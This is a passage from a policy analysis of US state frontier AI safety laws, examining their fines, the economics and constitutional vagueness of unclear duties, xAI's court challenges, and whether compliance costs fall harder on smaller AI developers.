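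The state's limited enforcement resources give firms some protection against lawsuits over minor violations. According to the floor analysis of SB 53, enforcement staff could cost California's Department of Justice at least the low hundreds of thousands of dollars. An attorney general who expected to recover $20,000 for a missing list of languages would have little reason to sue.

The enacted laws largely deal with Clark's complaint. No single state can impose a multi-million-dollar fine for a first violation, and judges must now consider severity, which Bores had expected them to do anyway. The California Chamber of Commerce, TechNet and the Computer & Communications Industry Association still objected to the reduced penalty in SB 53. In a letter quoted in the floor analysis, they wrote that the bill "imposes a $1 million fine for a possible paperwork error" and asked the state to focus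 on material failures. They described the maximum fine as if it were the usual one, although the bill does allow fines for paperwork errors.

The first objection in the letter was to sorting developers by size at all. The bill already exempted small firms from fines, so the letter was not a defence of them. If the legislature had accepted the objection and applied the same penalties to every frontier developer, a company with $50 million in revenue would have risked a fine of 2 percent of its revenue for each violation.

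### Fines too small to deter the largest firms

Frazier also raised the opposite objection to the 2025 bill, that its penalties might be too small for large companies. The later tenfold cut in the penalties made this problem worse. A company with $50 billion in annual revenue takes in $1 million about every ten and a half minutes.

It is more useful to compare the fines with the cost of obeying the law. If a new model would bring such a company an extra 1 percent of revenue, or about $1.4 million a day, and the company's framework requires two more weeks of testing before release, the delay would cost roughly $19 million in lost sales. Skipping the tests would cost at most $3 million in first-violation fines across the three states, even if all three sued and won. Anthropic warned in its letter supporting SB 53, which the floor analysis also quotes, that without the law, laboratories could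 face growing incentives to cut back their safety programs to compete. Fines of this size do little to offset that incentive for the largest companies.

Besides being fined, such a company could lose customers if it were publicly found to have broken its own safety commitments, and the state can sue it under other laws. California is seeking to make OpenAI surrender profits, an amount that would grow with the size of the business, unlike SB 53's penalty. These pressures probably matter more to a large developer than a $1 million fine, but they are much harder to predict.

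A higher flat cap would deter large companies better but would revive the complaint that penalties burden smaller firms. To equal 1 percent of annual revenue for a company with $50 billion in revenue, the maximum fine for a first violation would have to be $500 million, about a full year's revenue for the smallest company the states can fine.

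## What an unclear duty backed by a fine does

How a firm responds to a duty depends on the size of the fine and how well the firm can predict what a court will require. Economists have found that the same unclear duty can lead a rich firm to spend too much on compliance and a poor one to spend nothing. American courts judge an unclear law by whether its wording gives fair notice, and they accept vaguer wording in business regulation than in criminal law.

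### Who works out what the law requires

In the standard economic account, a legislature settles what a rule requires before anyone acts, while a court settles what a standard requires afterwards. Kaplow (1992) argues in *Rules Versus Standards* that rules usually cost more to write, because the legislature has to work out the right answer in advance. Standards cost more to follow and apply, because each firm has to predict what a court will decide and the court then has to decide it.

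Whether a precise rule is worth writing depends largely on how often people use the law. A speed limit is worth setting because millions of drivers would otherwise each have to work out a safe speed every day. SB 53 covers perhaps five to eight companies, so much less effort is wasted if each works out what adequate testing means. What counts as adequate also changes quickly, as OpenAI's repeated changes to its hacking tests show. Both points support Salib's defence of flexible wording in RAISE.

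Kaplow's other main consideration favours rules, because people are more likely to comply with a law when they can easily find out what it requires. If a court does not explain a standard until 2030, a developer releasing a model in 2027 cannot rely on that explanation.

Kaplow also separates the choice between rules and standards from the choice between simple and complex laws. A checklist of 200 required tests would be a complex rule, and "reasonable care" is a simple standard. Companies can therefore object to both vague terms and prescriptive mandates without contradicting themselves, though a legislature may find it hard to satisfy both objections.

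### Why uncertainty can push spending either way

A firm unsure of its duty does not simply aim for the middle, because errors in the two directions do not cancel out. *Deterrence and Uncertain Legal Standards* (Craswell and Calfee, 1986) presents the best-known model of why. The same model appeared a year earlier in a paper for the Federal Trade Commission, *Incentives to Comply with Uncertain Legal Standards* (Calfee and Craswell, 1985).

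Uncertainty about what the law requires can affect a firm's level of care in two ways. It gives a careless firm some chance of escaping liability, which weakens its reason to take care. But each extra bit of care also lowers the chance that a court will find the firm at fault, which gives it a reason to do more than the law requires. This second effect is strongest when even a slight violation leads to a large fine. Either effect can be the larger, and firms may over-comply even when the possible standards are spread evenly around the best level of care.

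The traditional advice for setting a fine is to divide the harm by the probability of punishment, so that an offender who escapes half the time pays double when caught. Calfee and Craswell found that when the fine is fixed and the standard is uncertain, the right fine is instead the extra harm from slightly worse conduct divided by the resulting rise in the chance of a fine. Suppose a little less testing adds $2 million in expected harm. The right fine is $20 million if the reduction also raises the chance of a fine by 10 percentage points, but $10 million if it raises the chance by 20 points. A legislature therefore needs some idea of how unclear the duty is to choose a sensible fine.

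The model assumes that firms can pay whatever a court orders. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell 1986) examines firms that cannot. A firm with $30,000 in assets treats a $100,000 liability the same as a $30,000 one, because it can lose no more than it has. Such a firm tends to take too little care and to enter risky businesses that it would avoid if it had to pay for all the harm.

Shavell also found that this problem is less severe when a firm can avoid all liability by meeting a known standard of care. A firm with modest assets may then take full care, because doing so protects everything it owns. An unclear standard removes much of that protection, since the firm can spend money on care and still lose the case.

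### A worked example

A simple example combines these results. It assumes that the state detects every violation. A clear duty costs $5 million to meet. An unclear duty may turn out to require spending anywhere from $0 to $10 million, with every amount equally likely, and the firm learns the required amount only after it has spent its money.

If a firm spends x on the unclear duty, the chance that the court requires more than x is 1 − x/10. Its expected cost is therefore:

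x + fine × (1 − x/10)

If a firm cannot pay the whole fine, the expected cost is calculated using the most it can lose instead. The table shows the expected cost of spending 0, 5 or 10 when the fine is 30 and when it is 1.

| Duty and firm | Spend 0 | Spend 5 | Spend 10 | Cheapest choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear duty, fine of 30, rich firm | 30 | 5 | 10 | 5 |
| Clear duty, fine of 30, firm with 8 to lose | 8 | 5 | 10 | 5 |
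| Unclear duty, fine of 30, rich firm | 30 | 20 | 10 | 10 |
| Unclear duty, fine of 30, firm with 8 to lose | 8 | 9 | 10 | 0 |
| Clear duty, fine of 1, either firm | 1 | 5 | 10 | 0 |
| Unclear duty, fine of 1, either firm | 1 | 5.5 | 10 | 0 |

The unclear duty requires 5 on average, the same as the clear one, but the rich firm spends twice as much on it and the smaller firm spends nothing. Each 1 that a firm spends on the unclear duty lowers its chance of a fine by 10 percentage points. That saves the rich firm 3 in expected fines, so it keeps spending until it is certain to comply. It saves the smaller firm only 0.8, less than the 1 it costs, so the smaller firm does better to spend nothing and risk losing everything it has.

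In this example, a firm complies with a clear duty if it has more than $5 million at stake, but with an unclear one only if it has more than $10 million at stake. Clearer wording would therefore bring firms between those amounts into compliance. Firms just above $10 million comply even when the duty is unclear, but the cost can take up much of their cash. The company in the previous section with only $20 million left after its training run would spend half of it on the unclear duty.

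The fine of 30 matches the maximum for a repeat violation in the 2025 version of RAISE, and the fine of 1 matches the current maximum for a first violation. With these figures, the example gives Clark's two complaints some support as applied to the 2025 bill, because a large penalty made the unclear terms expensive for companies with something to lose. Under the current laws, no firm would spend 5 just to avoid the fine, however clear the duty was. A firm could still choose to meet a clear duty that costs less than 1, such as sending the state a copy of a document. Fines of this size therefore suit paperwork duties better than expensive testing.

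### What the formula leaves out

The all-or-nothing choices come partly from the assumption that every level from 0 to 10 is equally likely. If the likelihood rose steadily to a peak at 5 and then fell steadily, the rich firm would spend about 9.2, and the smaller firm would still spend nothing.

In both Shavell's model and the example, care is something like effort, which does not use up the firm's assets. If the smaller firm had to pay for compliance out of the same 8, every dollar it spent would be a dollar the state could no longer take. It would then spend 4 on the unclear duty, compared with 5 on the clear one. MacMinn (2002), in *On the Judgment Proof Problem*, likewise found that some of Shavell's results change when care costs money. So the example is good evidence that an unclear duty can reduce a poor firm's compliance, but weaker evidence that the firm will stop complying altogether.

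Imperfect detection lowers the expected fine. If the state noticed one violation in four, a fine of 30 would have the same effect as a certain fine of 7.5. The rich firm would still spend 5 on the clear duty but would now spend nothing on the unclear one. The smaller firm would ignore both. Detection is a serious weakness in these laws because the state learns about most incidents only if the developer reports them.

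Courts also have discretion over the amount of the fine. Suppose a judge fined the firm 3 for each unit of shortfall, up to 30, instead of 30 for any shortfall. The rich firm would then spend about 6.7 on the unclear duty, much closer to the 5 it spends on the clear duty. This is one economic argument for the enacted laws' requirement that penalties reflect severity. The scaled fine would not change the smaller firm's decision, because a large shortfall would still cost it everything.

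The example also leaves out court orders, which can matter more than fines. A firm with 8 to lose can ignore the part of a fine it cannot pay, but it cannot lawfully keep selling a model after a court forbids it. California's current law allows only fines. In October 2026 Anthropic told Newsom that the state should be able to ask a court to block models that pose a serious risk (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic tells Governor Gavin Newsom courts should be able to block risky*). For a company that depends on one model, such an order could cost far more than the maximum fine, so an unclear test for granting it could bring back the over-compliance that smaller fines had reduced.

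The example also leaves out damage to a firm's reputation. Such damage hurts an established developer more than a start-up with few customers, although a public violation might frighten the start-up's investors.

### Why large firms ask for clarity

The example also suggests why large companies lobby for clearer wording even when they can afford the fines. The rich firm pays 10 under the unclear duty, so it would prefer any clear duty that costs less than 10, even one stricter than the average of 5.

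Baker and Raskolnikov, in *Harmful, Harmless, and Beneficial Uncertainty in Law*, reach a similar conclusion through a different argument. They study targeted enforcement, in which a regulator is more likely to pursue a firm the further it falls short of the requirement. Greater uncertainty makes a given effort more likely to fall far short of the requirement or far exceed it. The firm can be penalised for a large shortfall but gains nothing from a large surplus, so uncertainty leaves it worse off. They argue that this explains why sophisticated corporations will accept less favourable rules in return for clear ones. Their result depends on how the state enforces the law, and they find that uncertainty is harmless or even beneficial to firms in some other settings.

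State attorneys general have little reason to sue over trivial mistakes, so they will probably enforce frontier AI laws in a targeted way. If so, Clark's request for clearer definitions served the interests of any large developer, whatever its views on safety.

### When vagueness makes a law void

A law can be unclear enough to distort spending and still be valid. Under the due process clauses of the US Constitution, a court may strike down a law as "void for vagueness" if it either fails to give people of ordinary intelligence a reasonable opportunity to understand what it prohibits or is so open-ended that it invites arbitrary enforcement.

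Neither ground requires precise wording. In *Grayned v. City of Rockford* (1972), a man convicted after a demonstration outside a high school argued that an Illinois city's ban on noise that disturbed a school in session was too vague. The Supreme Court upheld the ban, observing that nobody can expect "mathematical certainty" from language. It found the meaning clear enough in the school setting, where people could tell whether a noise was disrupting lessons.

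Ten years later, in *Village of Hoffman Estates v. Flipside*, the court explained why some laws need to be clearer than others. Another Illinois municipality required shops to get a licence to sell items "designed or marketed for use" with illegal drugs. The court rejected a shop's challenge to the wording, reasoning that economic regulation can be less precise because its subject is often narrow, and because businesses plan ahead and can be expected to look up the law. They may also be able to ask the authorities what a provision means. Laws with civil penalties can be less precise than those with criminal ones because the consequences of a mistake are less severe. A requirement that the offender acted knowingly can also make vague wording more acceptable, since it protects people who break the law by accident.

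The court was strictest about laws that might inhibit constitutional rights, especially free speech. People who are unsure what they may say tend to hold back lawful speech. A civil regulator can also lose in court because its rules are unclear. In *FCC v. Fox Television Stations* (2012), the Supreme Court set aside indecency findings against two broadcasters because the regulator had not given them fair notice that brief swearing or nudity could break its rules.

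The frontier AI laws get most of the leeway available for unclear wording because they impose civil penalties on large companies with legal departments, and only the state can sue. But they also require companies to publish information, which gives a challenger an argument for the stricter speech test. And they mostly don't require proof that the developer acted knowingly.

### The NetChoice rulings on a children's privacy law

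The most useful recent ruling concerns California's Age-Appropriate Design Code Act, a 2022 law on how online services treat children. NetChoice, a trade association whose members include Amazon, Google and Meta, challenged the law in court before it took effect. In 2024 the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, kept in place an order blocking a requirement that businesses write reports on risks to children. The decision rested on free speech, although the judges also described part of the requirement as "vague and onerous".

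The case returned to the same Ninth Circuit judges, who addressed vagueness directly in *NetChoice, LLC v. Bonta* (2026), issued on March 12. One provision banned using a child's personal information in a way the business knew, or had reason to know, was "materially detrimental" to the child's health or "well-being". Others allowed certain uses of data only if the business could show a compelling reason that they were in the "best interests of children". Violations carried fines of up to $2,500 per child if negligent and $7,500 if intentional.

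California offered examples of material detriment, such as using a child's data to connect the child with an abuser. The judges called these extreme cases. A business would find it harder to judge whether sleep loss, distraction or hurt feelings counted, and the law gave no guidance on those. The law also referred to "a child", so a service with millions of young users could be liable for one child's reaction.

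The Ninth Circuit rejected the state's argument that family courts had applied the "best interests" test for years. It explained that a family judge applies the test to one child after hearing detailed evidence, while a business would have to apply it in advance to every child who might use its service. The phrase "reason to know" did not save the ban either, because it helps when a firm can tell whether the facts fit the law, but not when nobody can say which harms count.

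The judges kept these provisions blocked, along with a related one on manipulative design. Their ruling is preliminary, and they found only that NetChoice was likely to win on vagueness, but it shows that a civil law aimed at rich technology companies can fail the vagueness test.

The same law's vagueness problems did not come from "reasonable" or "appropriate", the words that AI companies complain about most. The law required businesses to estimate users' ages with a "reasonable level of certainty appropriate to the risks", and the trial judge did not think NetChoice was likely to prove this too vague. One of the blocked provisions also mentioned "appropriate safeguards", the phrase in the 2025 version of RAISE, but NetChoice's vagueness challenge concerned the other terms.

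### xAI's suits against state AI laws

xAI, the developer of the chatbot Grok, has brought the main vagueness challenge to an AI transparency law. California's AB 2013 requires developers of publicly available generative AI to post a "high-level summary" of their training data, covering 12 listed topics. The company sued on December 29, 2025, alleging that the law compelled speech, took its trade secrets and was too vague. As Goodwin explains, the vagueness claim rests partly on the fact that the law does not define how much detail a high-level summary needs, and the state had offered no guidance.

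PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law* (2026) explains why Judge Jesus Bernal refused to block the law on March 4, 2026. xAI had objected that the law did not define "dataset", but it used the word throughout its own complaint without apparent difficulty. It also objected that the law's list of 12 topics was open-ended, and the judge answered that a list need not be exhaustive to give fair warning. He accepted that the law might be unclear about systems a developer licenses from others, but xAI had not alleged that it operated any such systems.

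The judge thought xAI had a "distinct possibility" of winning on free speech, which was not enough for an order, and he considered its vagueness claim weaker. A spokesperson for the state's Department of Justice called the decision a "key win", according to Insurance Journal's *xAI Loses Bid to Halt California AI Data Disclosure Law* (2026).

The Ninth Circuit heard argument in xAI's appeal on November 18 and had not ruled ten days later, according to Popular AI's *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (2026). xAI still argues that AB 2013 is vague, and one of the judges asked California's lawyer where the state's power to demand information ends. The Knight Institute, a free speech organisation, filed a brief in July arguing that the public needs more transparency about AI systems (*xAI v. Bonta*, 2026). The law remains in force while the appeal is pending.

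Sokhansanj (2026), in *xAI's Challenge to California's AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)*, notes that two other developers, OpenAI and Anthropic, have posted summaries, and describes OpenAI's as particularly general. These summaries weaken the claim that nobody can understand the law. They also fit the economic theory, since the law has no penalty of its own and a company has little reason to give more detail than an unclear duty plainly requires. But short summaries may be all the legislature wanted.

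Colorado's AI Act could provide a closer test. On April 9, 2026, xAI sued the state's attorney general on constitutional grounds to stop enforcement of the act (Simpson 2026, *xAI v. Bonta*). As passed in 2024, the act required developers of high-risk systems to use "reasonable care" to protect consumers from algorithmic discrimination. A decision on whether that phrase gives an AI company fair notice would matter more to frontier developers than one on the meaning of "dataset".

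A third xAI suit shows that a company may not need a vagueness argument. Minnesota banned AI tools that produce fake nude images of real people, with penalties of $500,000 per violation. xAI challenged the ban as a restriction on speech, according to AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison*. A trial judge refused to block the ban, mainly because xAI had waited almost three months to sue and had not shown irreparable harm. An appeals court then temporarily blocked it, MPR News reported in *U.S. appeals court blocks Minnesota law barring 'nudified' photos in XAI lawsuit* (2026).

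### Which frontier AI terms are most exposed

No company appears to have challenged SB 53, RAISE or the Illinois act for vagueness. Sokhansanj expected xAI's speech and trade secret arguments to return in challenges to such laws, but noted that SB 53 lets developers redact trade secrets. The New York and Illinois laws have not yet taken effect, and fines of $1 million give the largest developers less reason to sue than the 2025 bill would have.

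A developer would not have to wait for a fine before suing. Bernal let xAI's case proceed because the company had complied only partly and the state would not rule out enforcing the law against it. A large frontier developer that left a disputed item out of its framework could probably bring a similar case.

The thresholds of 10^26 operations and $500 million in revenue would almost certainly survive a vagueness challenge, despite doubts about what counts toward them. The required framework topics should also survive, for the same reason as AB 2013's list. A company would have particular trouble claiming that a framework it wrote itself was too vague to follow.

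RAISE's ban on releases that created an "unreasonable risk" of critical harm would have been harder to defend, though courts would probably have upheld it too. "Unreasonable" is a familiar term from negligence law. Unlike a business trying to protect a child's "well-being", a developer would have known which harms counted, though it might not have known how much risk was too much.

The phrase most open to dispute in the enacted laws is probably "materially increased catastrophic risk", the condition for reporting a model's deception. The statutes set no baseline for the increase and do not define "materially".

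Both states and developers could cite *Johnson v. United States* (2015), in which the Supreme Court struck down a criminal sentencing clause that made judges estimate the risk posed by an imagined typical version of a crime. The court added that it did not doubt the validity of laws that apply a standard such as "substantial risk" to real conduct. A state would say that an incident report concerns a real event. A developer would answer that it has to imagine a future catastrophe to decide whether the event made one more likely. The state has the better argument because courts tolerate more vagueness in civil laws than in criminal ones, but a court could reasonably refuse to uphold a fine in a borderline case.

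The phrase "loss of control", which the federal FRONTIER Act draft does not define, is even more open to interpretation. If Congress passed the draft unchanged, a developer fined for not reporting a minor episode would have a stronger vagueness defence than under any current state law.

A successful challenge would probably have a narrow effect. A court that found the deception category too vague could block only that category, or only refuse a penalty in one case. Companies that want clearer duties are therefore more likely to get them from legislators and regulators than from judges.

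## Whether the burden falls harder on smaller firms

A developer that never breaks a frontier AI law still has to pay lawyers, test its models and keep records. Large developers in Illinois will have to pay an auditor too. Much of this cost is fixed, meaning that it does not grow in proportion to the business. A safety framework takes about as long to write for a company with $50 million in revenue as for one with $50 billion. If compliance costs a fixed amount F each year plus a share v of revenue R, the total as a share of revenue is:

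F/R + v

Only the first term depends on the company's size. If F is $5 million, that term is 10 percent for the company with $50 million in revenue and 0.01 percent for the one with $50 billion.

Compliance also takes staff time. A laboratory with 40 researchers that assigns two of them to safety reports gives up 5 percent of its research staff, while one with 2,000 researchers gives up only 0.1 percent. If such costs would make a new laboratory unprofitable, it may never open, leaving the established companies with one fewer competitor.

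### The 9,000 start-ups

Opponents of RAISE applied this argument to far more firms than the bill covered. Brianna January of the Chamber of Progress called the bill "an eviction notice for New York's 9,000 AI startups". The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, which campaigns for what it calls "Little Tech", circulated a memo against it. According to PYMNTS, IBM and Meta also argued that the bill would put unworkable burdens on small developers.

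Bores gave them the same answer he had given Clark, that the bill applied only to companies spending at least $100 million on training frontier models. Perhaps eight companies train at that scale. Even if all eight were based in New York, they would be fewer than one in a thousand of the 9,000 start-ups in January's figure, and the rest would have had nothing to write or file. The number of start-ups in New York therefore doesn't show what RAISE would have cost. The fixed-cost argument can apply only to the few young laboratories that train frontier models, or to indirect effects on everyone else.

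### What a covered firm might spend

Published estimates of the compliance burden on a covered firm are scarce, and the most specific one for RAISE came from language models. Rinehart (2025), in *Why New York’s New AI Legislation Is Problematic*, asked several leading models to read the bill and estimate how many hours a frontier developer would need to comply. The estimates ranged from 1,070 to 2,810 hours in the first year, and from 280 to 1,600 hours in each later year. A full-time employee works about 2,000 hours a year.

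Rinehart described a version of the bill that required regular outside audits. The legislature removed that requirement before passing the bill, so the estimate may be too high for the 2025 bill as passed, although the audits make it more relevant to Illinois.

Such estimates can vary widely. In an earlier article, *How much might AI legislation cost in the US?*, Rinehart (2025) told three chatbots to act as compliance officers and estimate the hours needed to comply with a proposed federal rule, which would have made developers of advanced models report to the Commerce Department every quarter. ChatGPT estimated 280 hours for the first year, Grok 380 and Claude 1,140. The department estimated 5,000 hours a year for all companies together. Rinehart divided this by 15, the most companies the department expected the rule to cover, to get 333 hours each. With eight companies, it would be 625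 hours each.

Rinehart concluded that officials tend to underestimate compliance costs. The evidence is mixed, since ChatGPT's figure for the federal rule was below the official one and Grok's was close to it. Rinehart did not compare the chatbots' answers with any company's actual spending, and admitted that all the estimates were "heroic". But the official figures are also a weak benchmark. Three trade groups told the department that 5,000 hours was far too low, and a 2018 review by Congress's auditors found that agencies had greatly overestimated some paperwork burdens and greatly underestimated others.

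The same article gives two rates that can be used to convert hours into money. California's economists assumed a blended wage of $56.40 an hour for privacy risk assessments, while an outside cybersecurity consultant costs about $148 an hour. Small firms are more likely to pay the higher rate because they have fewer in-house specialists. The table shows low and high versions of Rinehart's first-year estimate for RAISE, and a hypothetical programme that costs $5 million a year.

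| Annual revenue | 1,070 hours at $56.40 ($60,000) | 2,810 hours at $148 ($416,000) | $5 million programme |
|---|---|---|---|
| $50 million | 0.12% | 0.83% | 10% |
| $500 million | 0.012% | 0.083% | 1% |
| $50 billion | 0.00012% | 0.00083% | 0.01% |

If Rinehart's range is roughly right, the paperwork is a minor expense even for a laboratory with $50 million in revenue. Compliance would be a serious burden only if it cost millions of dollars. It could, because an estimate in hours leaves out the computing power for tests, and AI safety specialists earn far more than $56 an hour.

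Part of that larger sum is not really a cost of the law, because most of the largest developers already tested their models and published safety policies before any state required it. For them, the law adds only the cost of what it requires beyond that. A newcomer that had planned no testing would pay the full amount. Legislators might reasonably accept this, because a dangerous model needs testing whoever built it. It is harder to defend making a small laboratory spend as much as a large one on documents from which the state learns little.

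The $50 million row describes the 2025 bill. Under the enacted laws, a company of that size has only the lighter duties. The full programme applies only above the $500 million threshold, and a company just over that threshold would spend the largest share of its revenue on it, at most 1 percent.

Fixed costs would also multiply if every state wrote different rules. Andreessen Horowitz's *The Commerce Clause in the Age of AI* cites the Supreme Court's warning against "economic Balkanization" among the states. State frontier AI laws have not diverged in this way so far. The GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation* describes the California, New York and Illinois laws as a coherent regime with shared scope, definitions and core obligations. A developer can probably write one framework for all three states and adjust it for details such as reporting deadlines.

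The Illinois audit is the least predictable expense. The Center for American Entrepreneurship's *America needs a consistent national approach to AI regulation* (2026) objects that the infrastructure for credible audits does not yet exist. If only two or three firms can do the work when the audit requirement begins in 2028, they will be able to charge high prices, which will be a heavier burden on a developer with $600 million in revenue than on one with $50 billion.

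### Small firms under the EU's data protection law

The best evidence on how regulation affects technology firms of different sizes concerns the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which the EU began to enforce in May 2018. The law gives people rights over their personal data and requires firms to audit how they use that data. It applies to firms of all sizes, including foreign firms that sell to people in the EU.

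Complying with the GDPR seems to have cost firms much more than the fines did. *Economic Research on Privacy Regulation* (Johnson, 2024), a review, cites a survey-based forecast that the world's 500 largest companies would spend $7.8 billion on compliance. By September 2022, publicly disclosed fines for firms of all sizes totalled €2 billion. In another survey, 74 percent of small and mid-sized organisations had spent more than $100,000 on compliance.

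Johnson lists six studies that found greater harm to smaller firms. One of them, Koski and Valmari's *Short-term Impacts of the GDPR on Firm Performance*, compared European companies with American ones from 2014 to 2018. Profit margins at data-intensive European firms grew by 1.7 to 3.4 percentage points less than at their American counterparts, and small and mid-sized firms did worst.

Frey and Presidente (2024), in *Privacy regulation and firm performance*, used a larger sample of 276,638 patent-holding companies outside the EU. They estimated how much each industry in each country sold to European consumers, then checked whether firms in industries that sold more, and so were more exposed, did worse once enforcement began. Profits fell by 2.1 percent at exposed technology firms, but sales did not change, which suggests that compliance costs, not lost customers, reduced profits.

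Their results on size are less clear. They added European firms to the sample and compared small companies with large ones in three ways:

- By sales, the two groups fared about the same.
- By number of employees, the estimated loss was about two percentage points greater for small firms.
- By total assets, small firms had a statistically significant loss and large firms did not.

Frey and Presidente conclude that smaller companies bore the main burden, but they urge caution because their database contains too few small firms. They also do not claim to prove that the GDPR caused the losses.

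The effect on profits was no longer detectable from 2019, and the extra spending was mostly on one-off items. Rinehart's chatbot estimates of the cost of RAISE were also lower after the first year. Frontier developers' costs may fall less over time than those of firms under the GDPR, though, because each new model needs new tests and a new report.

*Privacy and Market Concentration*, by Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg, studied how the GDPR affected competition among the outside companies that supply websites with services such as advertising and visitor statistics. The published version covers more than 27,000 websites. In the week after enforcement began, the sites' use of these suppliers fell by 15 percent for EU visitors. Sites were more likely to keep the biggest suppliers, so market concentration rose by 17 percent. The overall increase in concentration had disappeared by the end of 2018,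 but it lasted in advertising, the category that regulators watched most closely.

Koutroumpis and colleagues, whose work Johnson also reviews, found that British industries under closer scrutiny from the data regulator had 12 percent less market entry and 13 percent more exit than other industries. Johnson emphasises that all these studies struggle to find an unaffected comparison group, because the GDPR affected companies around the world.

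This research supports the fixed-cost argument in general, but its estimates do not apply to frontier AI laws. The GDPR restricts the everyday use of personal data by a huge number of firms, whereas the state laws mostly require a handful of developers to publish and report information. A small firm in the European studies might have 30 employees and no outside funding, while even the smallest firm that trains a frontier model has had about $100 million to spend on it.

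The European evidence is a better guide to what a frontier AI law would do if it didn't exempt smaller firms. Demirer, who has studied how the GDPR affected firms' use of data, told MIT Sloan that policymakers may want to exempt some firms based on size. The three states already exempt smaller firms from most of the duties.

### What size thresholds do

American data show that exemptions can reverse the usual pattern, in which the burden falls harder on smaller firms. *The Cost of Regulatory Compliance in the United States* (Trebbi, Zhang and Simkovic, 2023) measures the share of each firm's wage bill spent on complying with regulation. It rates 19,636 work tasks by how closely each is related to regulation, then applies the ratings to government data on jobs and pay at about 1.2 million workplaces from 2002 to 2014. The average firm spent 1.3 to 3.3 percent of its wage bill on compliance,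 depending on how broadly compliance is defined.

The share was highest for firms with around 500 employees. In the published version, Trebbi and Zhang put it 47 percent above the share for the smallest firms and 18 percent above the share for the largest. These figures imply that the share was about 25 percent higher for the largest firms than for the smallest. The 2023 draft attributes the rise up to 500 employees largely to rules that exempt small businesses, and the fall beyond that size to fixed costs, since large firms can hand compliance to specialists. It found no sign that uneven enforcement explained the pattern.

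The measure has gaps that matter for start-ups. According to a summary for the Cato Institute, it leaves out outside lawyers and does not separately capture the cost of setting up a compliance system, which can keep new firms out of a market. Even so, the study suggests that under tiered laws like the state AI laws, the burden may be heaviest for a company just above $500 million in revenue, which has all the duties but little more money than an exempt rival.

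A company in that position might try to stay below the threshold. Garicano and colleagues (2016), in *Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution*, found strong evidence of this in France, where many labour laws apply once a firm has 50 workers. The firm must then set up a works council and a health and safety committee, among other duties. Far more French firms had 49 workers than 50, and the economists used the size of this gap to infer how costly firms considered the laws. They estimated that the laws were equivalent to a 2.3 percent tax on labour and reduced national output by about 3.4 percent.

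The French laws made small firms better off. In the economists' model, larger firms hired fewer people, which pushed wages down. Firms below the threshold paid the lower wages but didn't have the extra duties, so their profits rose by about 7 percent in the version of the model where wages adjust freely. A law that covers eight companies could not lower wages this way, but a tiered AI law could still help exempt laboratories by raising only their larger rivals' costs.

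Frontier developers have less reason than French firms to stay small. Suppose that crossing the $500 million revenue threshold costs a developer $5 million a year and that it keeps 20 percent of any extra revenue as profit. It would need another $25 million in revenue to cover the cost, so stopping at the threshold would be more profitable only if it could not expect revenue above $525 million. A company that doubles its revenue every year would pass through that range in less than a month, and one that grows by 20 percent a year would take a little over three months.

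The cost of the French duties also rose with each worker a firm added, while most of a developer's compliance costs stay the same as it grows. A developer might still delay a contract from December to January to put off the heavier duties for a year, but this would have little effect on competition.

### Firms outside the law

A start-up that trains no frontier model could still be affected if a law changed what its suppliers, customers or investors did. In its June 2025 letter, the AI Alliance predicted that suppliers of free, open models would bar New York companies from using them, leaving those companies to pay for a model or use an outdated one.

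The letter contained no data or examples. New York has since removed the 2025 bill's deployment ban, which was the main threat to open models. A developer now has much the same paperwork whether it releases a model openly or keeps it on its own servers. The idea that the current laws will cause the loss of open models is fairly weak conjecture.

The burden is more likely to reach smaller firms through contracts. Thompson Coburn's *Illinois's New Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, a law firm's advice to businesses, predicts that disclosures about transparency and restrictions on use will become standard when companies buy AI services. A developer whose framework promises to limit misuse has a reason to put matching terms in its contracts. A 12-person start-up that builds on the developer's model would have to accept those terms and might have to keep records of its compliance. But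 AI companies restricted how customers could use their models long before these laws, so the additional burden may be small.

The firm also expects buyers to examine frontier developers' public reports and audit summaries before choosing a developer. A laboratory below the revenue threshold does not have to publish a framework, but it may need one to win a bank or a hospital as a customer. European websites' decisions to keep their biggest suppliers after the GDPR are some evidence for this kind of effect, though most of the increase in concentration lasted only a few months.

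Investors could become more cautious too. Jia, Jin and Wagman, whose research Johnson summarises, found that the number of venture capital deals in EU technology firms fell by 26 percent after the GDPR took effect. Early-stage companies were among the worst affected. Foreign investors pulled back more than local ones, perhaps because they were less sure what the law would cost. That explanation would fit the idea that unclear duties do extra damage.

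Most of those European ventures had to comply with the GDPR themselves, so their investors were reacting to a direct cost. An investor in a start-up that only fine-tunes models has much less to fear from SB 53. For a young frontier laboratory, even $5 million a year is about 3 percent of a $150 million training run. Nobody appears to have measured the state laws' effect on investment, and it is too early to do so for New York and Illinois.

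A start-up that the law doesn't cover today may also come under it as the company grows. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, made this argument in October 2026 about a federal bill that he said Anthropic had written. *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (24/7 Wall St., 2026) reports that the draft set its threshold at 10^25 operations, a tenth of the usual state threshold. Sacks said some of the ideas could be reasonable for true frontier companies, but the bill would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley".

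At $3.60 per chip-hour, 10^25 operations cost about $10 million, so Sacks is right that a fixed threshold at that level would cover many more companies over time. His phrase "most of Silicon Valley" is an exaggeration, because most start-ups adapt or rent existing models and never train one at that scale. His warning also applies less to the state laws because they have a revenue threshold.

### Whether large laboratories gain from these laws

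A company can gain from a regulation that costs it money if the regulation costs its rivals more. January told MeriTalk that RAISE would be "stifling upstart competition". In October 2025, Sacks accused Anthropic of using fear to pursue regulatory capture, or shaping regulation to suit itself. Amodei replied that month that Anthropic had supported SB 53 partly because the law exempted smaller companies. He added that start-ups were among Anthropic's most important customers, so harming them would make no sense.

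The lobbying record mostly supports Amodei on SB 53. A laboratory that wanted to burden small rivals would have opposed the exemption, but Anthropic praised it. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), whose members include Amazon, Google and Meta, took the opposite position, arguing that small entities can develop models as capable and potentially as risky as those of large developers. That may well be true, but a law based on that argument would put more duties on small firms.

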